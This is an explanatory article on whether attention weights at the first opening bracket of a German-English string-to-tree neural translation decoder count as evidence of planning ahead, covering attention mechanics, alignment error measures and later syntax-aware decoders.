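# Reading attention weights as evidence of planning ahead in a neural decoder: what opening-bracket attention does and does not show

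## What is an opening bracket's attention weight?

Attention lets a neural network use some parts of its input more than others as it writes text one token at a time (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). At each step, the network gives every input position an attention weight, a number between 0 and 1, and reads an average of the input weighted by these numbers. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) brought the mechanism to machine translation. The weights are easy to print as a grid, with source words along one side and output words along the other, and people have used such grids ever since to study what a translation network is doing.

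In *Towards String-to-Tree Neural Machine Translation*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2017) trained a German-English system to write its English as a bracketed syntax tree. They found that the first opening bracket attended mostly to the German main verb or to marks such as question marks, and took this to suggest that the system plans ahead. An opening bracket is a surprising place to look for such evidence, since it doesn't translate any German word. How strongly the attention pattern supports their interpretation depends on what an attention weight is, how the network computes it, and where the information goes afterwards.

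### Encoder and decoder

A neural translator of that period has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers). The decoder generates the translation one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the tokens it has already generated.

The first systems of this kind encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected this was a bottleneck, especially for long sentences, and let the decoder use the source sentence again at every step. On English-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

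Their encoder consists of two recurrent networks, one running through the sentence from left to right and the other from right to left. Each network carries a single vector, its hidden state, along the sentence and updates it at each word. The source vector for a word joins the two hidden states at that word's position. In the German sentence "Jane hatte eine Katze." ("Jane had a cat."), the source vector at "hatte" combines a state computed from "Jane hatte" with one computed from everything from the full stop back to "hatte". Each source vector therefore carries information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the nearby words. A high weight at "hatte" in a grid shows that the decoder drew on that position, where the vector contains information about other words as well as the verb.

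For ordinary words, the weights often look sensible. Sennrich's lecture slides, *Neural Machine Translation Basics II*, illustrate this with "natürlich hat john spaß", where the English word "has" has 0.7 of its weight on "hat" and 0.1 on each of the other three words. Spreading weight across several words can also be useful. When Bahdanau and colleagues' system translated "the man" as "l'homme", the weights for "l'" fell on both English words, and the form of the French article depends on the noun after it.

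### Trees written as strings

The idea of writing a syntax tree as a sequence, so that an ordinary attention model can produce it, comes from parsing. Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues (2014), in *Grammar as a Foreign Language*, walked through each tree depth-first, writing a labelled opening bracket on entering a phrase and a closing one on leaving it. The result is a linearised tree. Aharoni and Goldberg took over the method with one change. Where the parser's trees had part-of-speech tags at the bottom, theirs had the English words themselves, and they left the tags out to keep the sequences short. For "Jane hatte eine Katze." the output is:

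(ROOT (S (NP Jane )NP (VP had (NP a cat )NP )VP . )S )ROOT

ROOT wraps the whole tree, S marks a clause, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase. Ten of the string's fifteen tokens are brackets. Strings for real sentences are longer, averaging about 50 tokens in the training data.

The decoder treats an opening bracket such as (S as a vocabulary item, just like the word "cat". Aharoni and Goldberg ran an automatic parser over the English half of their training data and changed almost nothing else. The only parameters their tree-writing system adds to the plain-text system are the vectors that represent the brackets. The decoder has to learn from examples to close the brackets it opens, since no rule forces it to, and such models mostly do learn this. When Vinyals and colleagues trained their parser on a small corpus of 40,000 sentences, it produced malformed trees for 25 of 1,700 test sentences.

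An opening bracket such as (S or (NP also labels a phrase before the decoder has written any of the phrase's words. The right label depends on what follows, so the format itself requires some sensitivity to later material, whatever else the decoder may be doing.

The network is a standard attention model, so it computes a set of weights at every step, including when it outputs a bracket. Nobody designed those weights to mean anything for a bracket. In the parser of Vinyals and colleagues, which took an English sentence and output its tree, the weight was sharply concentrated on one word while the network wrote out the tree, and moved right once the network had processed that word. In translation between languages with different word orders, attention has no such simple path to follow.

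### One step of the decoder

Aharoni and Goldberg used the translation toolkit Nematus. Sennrich, Firat and colleagues (2017) give its equations in *Nematus*. Here, *i* numbers the source positions and *j* the output tokens, while Bahdanau and colleagues use the two letters the other way round. The source vector at position *i* is hᵢ, the output token at step *j* is yⱼ, and the decoder's hidden state after step *j* is sⱼ.

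The step begins by combining the previous token with the previous state into an intermediate state:

s′ⱼ = GRU₁(yⱼ₋₁, sⱼ₋₁)

GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small trained network that proposes a new state and then blends it with the old one:

s′ⱼ = (1 − z′ⱼ) ⊙ s̃′ⱼ + z′ⱼ ⊙ sⱼ₋₁

Here s̃′ⱼ is the proposal, z′ⱼ is a list of gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication component by component. Where a gate value is close to 1, the old number stays almost unchanged, so information the decoder picked up early can last for many steps.

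Next the decoder scores each source position against the intermediate state:

eᵢⱼ = vₐᵀ tanh(Uₐs′ⱼ + Wₐhᵢ)

Uₐ and Wₐ are trained matrices. The function tanh maps each component to a value between −1 and 1, and the trained vector vₐ (the raised T marks a transpose) reduces the result to a single score. A high score means that source position *i* matches the intermediate state well, by a standard learned in training.

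The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, and the weights produce the context vector:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eₖⱼ)

cⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼhᵢ

In the first line, exp is the exponential function and the sum runs over all source positions *k*. In the second, the context vector cⱼ is the attention-weighted average of the source vectors.

A second gated unit then updates the state with what the decoder has just read:

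sⱼ = GRU₂(s′ⱼ, cⱼ)

Finally the decoder works out a probability for every possible next token:

tⱼ = tanh(sⱼWₜ₁ + E[yⱼ₋₁]Wₜ₂ + cⱼWₜ₃)

p(yⱼ) = softmax(tⱼWₒ)

E[yⱼ₋₁] is the previous token's vector, tⱼ is a final intermediate vector, and the remaining W's are trained matrices. Sennrich and colleagues summarize the order as look, update, generate. The 2014 design generated the token before updating the state.

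An opening bracket's attention weight on a source word is αᵢⱼ at a step *j* whose output is an opening bracket. The phrase "the bracket's attention weight" is slightly loose, because the decoder computes the weights before it picks the token. At the step that produces (S, for example, the intermediate state reflects (ROOT and everything earlier, but not (S itself. In both designs, the weight is part of the decision to write the bracket, but the calculation does not separate that decision from any other use the decoder may have for the same information.

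### Why the weights always add up to 1

Suppose the four German words get scores of 1, 3, 0 and 1 at some step. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the full stop, which would be a fifth source token.

| Source word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| hatte | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 |
| eine | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Katze | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 |

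The exponentials add up to 26.52, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The exponential exaggerates differences, so "hatte", which scores two points higher than "Jane", gets more than seven times the weight. The context vector is then about three quarters the vector at "hatte", plus a little of each of the others.

The weights depend only on the gaps between the scores. Scores of −10, −8, −11 and −10 give the same weights as the scores in the table, although every one of them looks like a poor match. Because the weights always sum to 1, they cannot show that nothing in the source is relevant at this step. Four equal scores, however low, give weights of 0.25 each.

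The decoder may well need nothing from the source to write some brackets. To write the )NP after "a cat", for example, it needs to track which phrase is still open and whether that phrase is complete, and it could get both from its own state. Attention still gives it a weighted average of the source vectors at that step.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that requiring attention weights to sum to 1 can force a network to put weight on a token with no content. In its toy task, the network must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero at every other position. A single softmax attention layer can drive its error towards zero only by putting nearly all its weight, at every position without a trigger, on the first token, which just marks the start of the sequence. That token becomes an attention sink, a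 position that receives much attention but provides little useful information. If the weights do not have to sum to 1, a network can solve the same task with no weight on the first token. Large models also develop attention sinks, which are hard to remove. In an experiment reported in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), developers gave each attention head an artificial sink to absorb unneeded weight, but in several heads the first token still received a substantial share.

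Ran-Milo's theorems cover networks that attend within a single sequence, so they do not carry over directly to Nematus. The second gated unit in Nematus gives the decoder another way to ignore the context vector. When the unit's gates are close to 1, the state keeps s′ⱼ and takes in hardly anything from the context vector. The context vector also enters the output layer, which has no gate, but the trained matrices there can keep its influence on a particular choice small. A grid of attention weights therefore doesn't show whether the decoder relies on those weights or mostly ignores them.

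### What reaches the decoder by other routes

It is tempting to picture the decoder as starting blank and finding the verb by looking for it. The equation for the starting state rules that out:

s₀ = tanh(W × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n)

W is a trained matrix and *n* is the number of source tokens. Before its first step, the decoder receives a transformed average of all the source vectors, including the one at "hatte". (The 2014 design started from the right-to-left encoder's last state, which also depends on the whole sentence.) The first step has no earlier output to use, so everything in s′₁ specific to this sentence comes from s₀, which gives the decoder some information about the verb before it attends to anything.

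It is harder to say how much information the starting state carries. *Neural Machine Translation with Word Predictions* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2017) used the starting state of a Chinese-English system to guess which words would appear in the human translations, in any order. The system used the tutorial code that Nematus grew from, and its decoder also started from the average source vector. Of the top ten guesses, 45% were right, and these covered 17% of the words in the translations. The top thousand guesses covered 67%. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this is far better than chance, though it gives only a rough idea of the coming sentence. The figures probably overstate the starting state's information somewhat, because the network that made the guesses also read an attention-weighted average of the source vectors.

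A decoder may also carry information that it hardly uses. Weng and colleagues cite a finding by Britz and colleagues (2017) that the value of the starting state made no difference to translation quality, so a vector of zeros would work as well. Weng and colleagues disagreed, and got better translations by training the starting state to predict the output words. Their result shows that a richer starting state can help, but not how much a decoder without that training relies on its starting state.

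The first step could still give the verb the highest attention weight if the decoder's starting state were all zeros. The intermediate state would then be the same for every sentence, but the source vectors would still differ, so a fixed scoring pattern could favour the position whose vector is most like a main verb's.

The other route is through the decoder's later steps. The context vector enters the state sⱼ, which feeds the next step, and so on to the end of the sentence. What the decoder reads while writing a bracket can therefore influence much later words. Sennrich makes a related point in the lecture slides, using these recurrent connections to explain how a system can translate correctly even though its attention weights are concentrated on the wrong words.

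In the example sentence, (S is the second output token and "had" is the seventh. If the decoder reads "hatte" at step 2, it can carry that information through the next four steps, which produce (NP, "Jane", )NP and (VP, and use it to help produce "had". But the decoder attends to the source again at step 7, so it can also read "hatte" then. The architecture allows both, and the weights at step 2 would be the same in either case.

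### One distribution or ninety-six

Nematus produces a single attention distribution for each output token. This helped make the 2017 observation possible, because the first bracket had one row of weights to inspect. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which most current language models build on and which has no such single row.

A Transformer has no recurrent state. It is a stack of layers, each with several parallel attention mechanisms, called heads, that have their own trained matrices. The decoder uses two kinds of attention. In cross-attention, an output position attends to the source sentence, as in Nematus. In self-attention, it attends to positions in its own sequence, and a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity so their weights are zero. The standard model of Vaswani and colleagues has six decoder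 layers with eight heads each, which gives 48 cross-attention distributions per output token. Their larger model has sixteen heads per layer, which gives 96. Each model's decoder also has the same number of self-attention distributions per token.

In a model with several attention heads, finding out what a bracket attends to means picking one head or averaging over many. Vaswani and colleagues argue for several heads because a single head has to average over different kinds of information. The same problem makes attention weights in Nematus harder to interpret, since one row of weights has to serve the choice of label, any preparation for later words, and whatever else the step requires.

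GPT-type models have no separate encoder. Serret (2026) explains in *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* that the inputs to their attention all come from one sequence. If such a model translates from German, its attention weight is divided among the German words and the English tokens written so far, so a bracket can attend almost wholly to an earlier bracket. In the 2017 system, all the weight must go to the German input. Earlier output reaches the decoder only through its state and the vector for the previous token, neither of which appears in the grid.

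### What would count as planning

To test whether a decoder plans, we need a definition of planning that an experiment could show it fails to meet. Recent work on language models supplies one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say a model plans when it represents a future token at an earlier position and that representation causally influences the tokens leading up to it. A model that improvises settles on each token only when it gets there. They turn this distinction into formal tests. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly describes planning as internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what the model generates. Both definitions require a causal effect, but an attention weight by itself records only the proportions in which the decoder mixed its source vectors.

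Planning ahead means holding information, at an early step, about a specific later part of the output, where that information then helps cause what the decoder writes. For a decoder that writes trees, the later part might be a word such as "had" or the shape of a phrase it has not begun.

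## What did the 2017 study find at the first opening bracket?

Aharoni and Goldberg set out to improve translation, and their remark about planning is one short paragraph near the end of the paper. Older statistical systems that translated into syntax trees were good at changing word order between languages. Aharoni and Goldberg wanted to know whether a neural system would benefit similarly from writing trees, and most of their evidence concerns that question.

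### The two systems and their scores

Aharoni and Goldberg trained two systems on 4.5 million German-English sentence pairs from a 2016 news translation competition. One learned to produce trees, and the other, a baseline, learned to produce plain English. Both split rarer words into smaller pieces and trained until ten checkpoints in a row brought no improvement on separate development sentences. To score the tree system, Aharoni and Goldberg deleted the brackets from its output and compared the remaining words with a human translation.

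| System | BLEU, 2015 test set | BLEU, 2016 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, single model | 27.33 | 31.19 |
| Trees, single model | 27.36 | 32.13 |
| Plain text, five models combined | 28.62 | 32.38 |
| Trees, five models combined | 28.70 | 33.24 |

The two systems tied on the 2015 sentences, and the tree system led by a little under one point on the 2016 ones. The tree system did better with less training data, scoring higher in all twelve comparisons that Aharoni and Goldberg report in their conference slides, sometimes by more than 2 points. Those experiments used 140,000 to 180,000 training pairs from German, Russian or Czech.

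The paper describes the syntactic information as the only difference between the two main systems. This is essentially true of the architecture, but the supplement lists some differences in training. The tree system trained for two weeks in batches of 40 sentences, and the baseline trained for one week in batches of 80. The length limit was 150 tokens for the tree system and 50 for the baseline. A higher limit makes sense because trees are longer than sentences, but the two systems probably didn't learn from exactly the same sentences.

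The tree system wrote valid trees for 5,970 of the 6,003 development sentences. This shows that it kept track of the brackets it had already opened, a task that requires no information about later output.

It also changed the word order more than the baseline did. To measure this, Aharoni and Goldberg gave each English word a hard alignment, linking it to the German word with the highest attention weight. They then added up the jumps between neighbouring words:

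d(s, t) = (1/n) Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ |a(i) − a(i−1)|

Here *s* is the German sentence, *t* is its English translation, *n* is the number of words in *t*, and a(i) is the position of the German word aligned to the *i*-th English word. A word-for-word translation in the original order moves one place at a time and scores just under 1. In the paper's opening example, the tree system scores 2.73 and the baseline 1.27. Across the 2015 test set, the tree system produced clearly fewer translations in the lowest score band than the baseline did.

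They then used the trees and alignments to extract rules that match a piece of English tree to an order of German words. Of 233,657 rules, 22,914 (9.8%) change the order of the parts. The most common of these puts an English verb before its object where the German has the object first, as in "dass Jane eine Katze hatte" ("that Jane had a cat"). These rules are sensible for German and English. However, both analyses use the attention weights of words and leave out those of brackets. A separate problem is that both analyses assume attention picks out the right German word.

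In the human comparison, two crowd workers saw the English reference and the two systems' outputs for each of 500 sentences, without the German. They preferred the tree system's translation in 186 cases and the baseline's in 154. The other 160 were ties or disagreements. If the workers had no overall preference, a split at least as uneven as 186 to 154 would occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the tree system's translations were better.

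### What the paper claims about the bracket

Aharoni and Goldberg also looked at the brackets' attention weights. They say that "making full sense of the attention patterns of the syntactic elements" remains a challenge, but they report one clear trend. The very first bracket "consistently attends to the main verbs or to structural markers" (such as question marks and hyphens) in the German sentence. They describe this trend as "suggesting a planning-ahead behavior of the decoder".

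The claim in the slides is broader because it refers to "the tree's opening brackets", not only the first one. The slides give "hatte", from the sentence about Jane's cat, as an example of the main verb. They conclude, more cautiously, that the system has implicitly learned some German syntax and "possibly plans the decoding accordingly".

It matters whether the decoder attends to the verb only at the first opening bracket or at all of them. If it also attends to "hatte" at the (NP before "a cat", it can hardly be preparing to write "had", because it has already written it. Attention to the verb would then look more like something the decoder does whenever it writes a bracket. The paper describes the pattern more narrowly and precisely than the slides do, so the claim to test is the one about the first bracket.

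Even that wording doesn't specify which token Aharoni and Goldberg mean. In their printed example, the first bracket is (ROOT, which the decoder can write without reading any German. If the pattern occurs at (ROOT, the attention can't be helping to choose the current label, so anything the decoder reads there is either used at a later step or not used at all. If they meant (S, the first bracket whose label varies, then a verb or a question mark could help the decoder choose the label at that step.

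The slides' first conclusion, about German syntax, is easier to defend than the one about planning. Shi, Padhi and Knight showed in 2016 that a translation encoder's vectors contain enough information to predict a sentence's tense, voice and phrase structure with high accuracy. A decoder that regularly picks out the verb is probably using information of this kind, but it could do so without using the verb to prepare any later part of the sentence.

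### Four of the examples

The paper prints eleven German sentences with both systems' translations. It underlines the German word that the first bracket attended to and the English word most strongly aligned to it.

The most suggestive example is the headline "Dutzende türkischer Polizisten wegen 'Verschwörung' gegen die Regierung festgenommen". Its only verb form is the last word, the participle "festgenommen" ("arrested"). The tree system's decoder attended to this word at the first opening bracket, before it had written any English. It then wrote "dozens of Turkish police arrested for 'conspiracy' against the government", with the verb in fifth place, where English needs it. The baseline got as far as "against the government" without a verb. A decoder that plans ahead might well behave as the tree system did.

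The second example is less clear. The verb in "Achenbach habe für 121 Millionen Euro Wertgegenstände für Albrecht angekauft" has two parts, the auxiliary "habe" ("has") in second position and the participle "angekauft" ("bought") at the end. The first bracket attended to "habe", and the translation was "Achenbach has bought valuables for Albrecht for 121 million euros".

Grammars usually call "angekauft" the main verb of this sentence and "habe", the finite verb that agrees with the subject, its auxiliary. Aharoni and Goldberg don't define "main verb". Perhaps they meant the finite verb where there is one and some other verb form where there isn't, as in the headline, which would cover both cases.

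The word "habe" indicates a full clause with a singular subject, but very little about what Achenbach did. "Angekauft" would be more useful to a decoder preparing to write "bought". The vector at "habe" contains some information from the rest of the sentence, so the example doesn't rule out such preparation, but it fits better with a decoder that is determining what kind of clause to write.

In "Apollo investierte 2008 1 Milliarde $ in Norwegian Cruise", the attended word is "investierte" ("invested"). The verb is the second word in both the German sentence and the English translation, so it doesn't have to move. The tree system improved on the baseline by moving the date. It wrote "in 2008" at the end, whereas the baseline left "2008" straight after the verb. The tree system also inserted a stray "EUR" before the dollar sign. It is hard to see how attending to the verb would have helped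 the decoder place the date.

The last example has no verb. "Hopfen und Malz - auch in China eine beliebte Kombination" became "Hops and malt - a popular combination in China", and the first bracket attended to the hyphen. The hyphen divides the topic from the comment on it, much as a verb might, so calling it a structural marker is reasonable. But Aharoni and Goldberg don't say in advance what belongs in that category, and the list in the slides ends with three dots. They could have counted a comma or a conjunction too, and each match is weaker evidence when more kinds of token qualify.

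In the headline, the underlined word "arrested" is the English word most strongly aligned to "festgenommen". The decoder therefore attended to the German verb again when it wrote the English one, and may not have needed to attend to it earlier.

### What the paper doesn't report

Aharoni and Goldberg don't quantify "consistently." They don't report how many sentences they checked or in what share of them the first bracket attended to a verb or a marker. They also don't report a chance rate, which is how often a randomly chosen German word would have counted as a success.

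The printed examples can't fill this gap because Aharoni and Goldberg, though they call them representative, chose them to show improvements in word order and overall sentence structure. Verbs often change position between German and English, so the examples may include more sentences in which the verb matters than a random sample would. They are also mostly good translations. Bad translations would have been useful for comparison, because if the decoder attended to the verb at the first bracket just as reliably before a garbled sentence, that would suggest the attention does little for the output.

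The paper includes one full grid of attention weights that covers the brackets, but gives no totals for brackets after the first, so readers can't tell whether the second or the tenth attends to verbs less often than the first. The underlining also doesn't show how large the weights are. In a long sentence, the word with the highest weight can have only a small share of the total.

Aharoni and Goldberg evidently trained their systems more than once, because a footnote compares reordering scores across "different runs". The gaps in the lower score bands, which contain most of the translations, were the same from run to run, but small differences in some higher bands were not. They don't report whether the bracket pattern also appeared in every run. Two networks with the same design and data can learn different attention patterns, particularly at a step where the output is easy to predict.

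The 2017 study didn't include an intervention either, such as moving the first bracket's attention from the verb to another word to see whether the translation changed. Its only evidence for planning is where the decoder attended. Relying on that kind of evidence was normal at the time, and "suggesting" is a fair word for what it shows.

### Do the better translations support the planning claim?

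We would expect a decoder that plans ahead to produce better word order and more fluent sentences, and the tree system did both to some degree. The planning interpretation would have been harder to believe if the system had reordered less than the baseline, so the translation results support it a little. But writing trees could improve translations in several other ways, and some later systems show that the gains don't depend on what happens at an opening bracket.

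Eriguchi, Tsuruoka and Cho (2017), in *Learning to Parse and Translate Improves Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network both to translate and to predict the steps of an English parser. After training, they removed the parsing part and let the decoder write plain English. BLEU still rose from 17.88 to 18.84 for Japanese, from 11.22 to 12.06 for Czech and from 12.03 to 12.46 for Russian. For German, the change from 16.61 to 16.41 was not significant, but a second measure that gives more weight to word order rose from 73.75 to 75.03. These decoders wrote no brackets when they translated, so the syntax helped by changing what the network learned. The same could be true of much of the improvement in the 2017 opening-bracket study.

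The trees may not even need to be grammatical. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation*, built a decoder with one recurrent network for the tree and another for the words. They trained it on ordinary syntax trees and on balanced binary trees, which they made by repeatedly cutting the English sentence in half regardless of grammar. For Japanese-English, the binary trees gave a BLEU score of 23.14, against 21.59 with labelled phrase-structure trees and 21.10 for a plain system.

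Wang and colleagues also trained a system by Aharoni and Goldberg's method for comparison. It scored 21.55 for Japanese-English, slightly above the plain system. For German-English, the language pair of the original study, it scored 31.79 against the plain system's 32.26. It beat the plain system by much more for Oromo, an Ethiopian language with only 6,500 training pairs, averaging 12.66 over six runs against 10.90. The German-English system was trained on 200,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, so this does not repeat the 2017 experiment, but the benefit of writing linearised trees seems to vary a good deal with the data.

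A more direct comparison would use translations from a single tree-writing system. If attending to the verb at the first bracket helps the decoder plan, translations where it does so should be better than translations of similar sentences where it doesn't. Aharoni and Goldberg had the weights and translations needed for this comparison but don't report one.

### Have later decoders shown the same pattern?

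Many later systems produce some form of syntax along with the translation, but several have no equivalent of the first bracket's attention. In the system of Eriguchi and colleagues, the translation decoder updates its state and attends to the source only when it produces a word, so the parser's structural steps have no attention weights of their own. Nadejde and colleagues, in *Predicting Target Language CCG Supertags Improves Neural Machine Translation* (2017), had the decoder alternate between words and supertags, which are detailed grammatical labels for single words. A supertag conveys information about the surrounding structure, but no token opens the whole sentence as the first bracket does.

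*Towards Neural Machine Translation with Latent Tree Attention* (2017) describes the reverse of Eriguchi's arrangement. Its decoder uses attention only when it produces a phrase node, not a word. It attends to phrases in a tree of the source sentence, and the weight on each phrase depends on how similar the phrase's place in that tree is to the decoder's place in its own tree. A high weight would identify a matching phrase, which might contain the verb along with much else.

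Wang and colleagues were in a better position to check, because they had a system of the 2017 type and their own decoder also attends to the source when it chooses each grammar rule, starting at the top of the tree. But they analysed BLEU scores and translation lengths and did not re-examine the bracket pattern. Their decoder was worse at matching the length of the human translation when it used syntax trees than when it used binary trees. They suggest that sentences with similar numbers of words can have syntax trees of very different depths, which probably makes it hard for the model to plan the structure in advance. This explanation is a guess about a different decoder, but the length result suggests that a system can write its trees from the top down and still have trouble with the overall shape of the sentence.

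The most recent of these decoders, described in *Top-down string-to-dependency Neural Machine Translation* (Kondo, Sudoh and Matsumoto, 2026), uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The word at the top, the root, is usually a verb. The decoder writes the root's part of speech first, then everything to the left of the root, then the root itself. In the paper's example, it starts with the tag for a third-person singular present-tense verb, then writes a whole opening phrase beginning with "Until" before the verb, "is".

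This decoder has to choose the verb's tag at its first step, which would immediately explain any attention to the source verb at that step. Kondo and colleagues evaluate the translations but don't analyse the attention. On Romanian-English, their decoder did slightly worse than a Transformer on sentences with no verb (39.58 against 40.00) and better on sentences with seven (35.94 against 34.95). This could be because choosing a verb early helps with complicated sentences, but the two systems differ in many other ways, and for most verb counts the gap was smaller than the variation between test samples.

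None of these three groups, Eriguchi's, Wang's or Kondo's, repeated the 2017 observation or tested the planning interpretation. *Discrete Structural Planning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) comes closest to disagreeing directly. It lists Aharoni and Goldberg's system among several that write syntax and states that none of them plans the structure before translating. The paper uses "planning" in a narrower sense. Its system writes a short series of codes for the sentence's structure, then a marker that ends the codes, and only then the translation. The 2017 decoder mixes its brackets with its words, so it doesn't plan by this standard. It could still hold information about a later verb in its internal state while it writes the first bracket, which the 2018 paper doesn't test.

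## Is the most-attended source word the one a bracket is aligned to?

Aharoni and Goldberg's result about the first bracket is based on one German word per sentence. Picking that word from a row of weights requires a rule for turning weights into links. Researchers have often checked such rules against links that people drew by hand or that other software produced. The results are mixed, and one of the worst comes from a German-English system very similar to the one in the 2017 study.

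### From weights to links

The usual rule for producing a hard alignment, which Aharoni and Goldberg used for their reordering score, links each output token to the source word with the highest weight, even when that weight is small. A stricter rule also produces a hard alignment but keeps only weights above a threshold. Aharoni and Goldberg used this rule, with a threshold of 0.5, to extract their grammar rules. Because the weights in a row sum to 1, at most one source word can pass that threshold, and often none does. If a row gives three German words weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the first rule links the output token to the first word and the second leaves it unlinked.

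Their underlined examples involve two steps. The first is to find the German word that the opening bracket attended to most, by comparing the weights in the bracket's row. The second is to find the English word "most strongly aligned" to that German word, by comparing the weights in the German word's column, which come from different decoder steps. The weights in a column don't have to sum to 1. Even a German word that the decoder hardly used has a largest entry in its column, so the second step always produces an English word.

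Both steps can go wrong. In the first, the largest weight may barely exceed the second largest, or it may fall on a neighbour of the word that matters. The second step can pick an English word that doesn't translate the German one, as happened in one of the printed examples. In "Er ging einen Monat nicht zu Arbeit" ("He didn't go to work for a month"), the attended word is evidently "ging" ("went"). The tree system wrote "he did not go to work a month", and the underlined words are "did" and "go", which is a good match. The plain-text baseline wrote "he went one month to work", but the underlined word is "one", the word after "went".

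The second step is also a rough check on the first. When "festgenommen" leads to "arrested" and "investierte" to "invested", the tree system's attention weights for words are highest on the right source words in those sentences. The bracket's highest weight is therefore less likely to be on the wrong word, though the bracket's row of weights could behave differently from the rows for words.

### Grading the links between words

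To grade an alignment, researchers compare it with links that human annotators have marked as either sure or possible. The standard measure is the alignment error rate, or AER, which Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, gives as:

AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A is the set of links under test, S is the set of sure links, and P is the set of possible links, which here includes the sure ones. Vertical bars denote the number of links in a set. An AER of 0 means that the system found every sure link and proposed nothing outside the possible ones. The annotators' links belong to a particular human translation, so testers usually record the weights under forced decoding, in which they feed that translation to the decoder word by word, regardless of what it would have generated.

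In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) applied the measure to 508 hand-aligned German-English sentences. They trained two recurrent systems on the same 4.2 million sentence pairs. In the first, the decoder computed each row of weights without any record of what it had already read from the source. In the second, which used input-feeding, the decoder also received a vector containing the previous step's context. The first system had an AER of 0.60 and the second 0.37. GIZA++, a statistical word-alignment program, had 0.31.

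Attention can therefore come fairly close to a dedicated aligner, but a modest design change makes a large difference. Nematus is more like the input-feeding system, because its decoder state also carries earlier context vectors forward.

The results also varied with the kind of word. When the decoder wrote a noun, an average of 68% of its attention went to the German words that the annotators had linked to that noun. The figure was 49% for verbs, 36% for particles such as "off" and "up", and 54% for all words together.

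The input-feeding system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, so error is unlikely to explain the low figure for verbs. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb requires reading other parts of the sentence. Of the attention to source words other than the one aligned to the verb, 16% went to adverbs and negation, 14% to punctuation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. The most-attended word can therefore be one that helps the decoder choose a verb's form. The choice of a bracket's label probably depends even more on the surrounding sentence.

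Conjunctions such as "and" are closer to brackets than verbs or nouns are, since they mostly show how parts of a sentence fit together. Half of their attention missed the linked words, and 28% of that half went to punctuation. That is about 14% of their total attention, compared with about 7% for verbs and 5% for nouns. Ordinary systems therefore also attend to punctuation when writing ordinary words, so this behavior is not unique to a decoder writing structural tokens.

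### Off by one

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, made a similar comparison in six translation directions, using models that the University of Edinburgh had built with Nematus for the 2016 news translation competition. For each output word, they checked whether the source word chosen by fast-align, another statistical aligner, also had the highest attention weight. They left out words that fast-align didn't link to anything.

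| Direction | Words where attention and fast-align agree |
|---|---|
| German-English | 14.9% |
| English-German | 77.2% |
| Czech-English | 78.0% |
| English-Czech | 76.1% |
| Russian-English | 72.5% |
| English-Russian | 73.4% |

In the German-English sentence that Koehn and Knowles print, every link appears to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation. The translations were good, and the model's score of 34.5 BLEU on the 2016 test set was higher than that of either of Aharoni and Goldberg's single models. Differences between the two languages can't fully explain the mismatch, because the same pair in the other direction gave 77.2%. Koehn and Knowles call the result an outlier but say they had seen an equally large mismatch with other training data.

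It would be wrong to apply the 14.9% to Aharoni and Goldberg's tree system, even though they also studied German-English and used the same toolkit and data from the same competition. The Edinburgh model wrote plain English, and adding brackets changes what the decoder has to do at every step. Aharoni and Goldberg noticed "off-by-1" links in their own baseline. They judged the tree system's links "more sensible" by looking at examples, but they could have run fast-align on its words, as Koehn and Knowles did for their own system, and reported a figure.

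Their reordering results don't depend much on this. The reordering score counts only jumps between German positions, and moving every position by one doesn't change the jumps. The extracted rules mostly record which part of a German phrase comes first, and a uniform shift preserves that order too. So sensible reordering rules are only weak evidence that the links are right.

The claim about the first bracket is more vulnerable to error because it depends on exactly which word has the highest weight. In the question "Hat Jane eine Katze gekauft?" ("Did Jane buy a cat?"), the German participle comes right before the question mark. The weights below for this example are invented. The last column shows which word would have the highest weight if all the weights moved one place to the right, with the question mark keeping its own.

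| Output token | Hat | Jane | eine | Katze | gekauft | ? | Highest | Highest after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bracket | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | gekauft | ? |
| Did | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Hat | Jane |
| Jane | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Jane | eine |
| buy | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.05 | gekauft | ? |
| a | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00 | eine | Katze |
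| cat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 | Katze | gekauft |
| ? | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 | ? | ? |

Before the shift, all six words have the right link, and the AER is 0. Afterwards, only the question mark has the right link, and the AER is 1 − (1 + 1)/(6 + 6), or 0.83. The German word "gekauft" now leads to "cat", much as "ging" led to "one" in the baseline.

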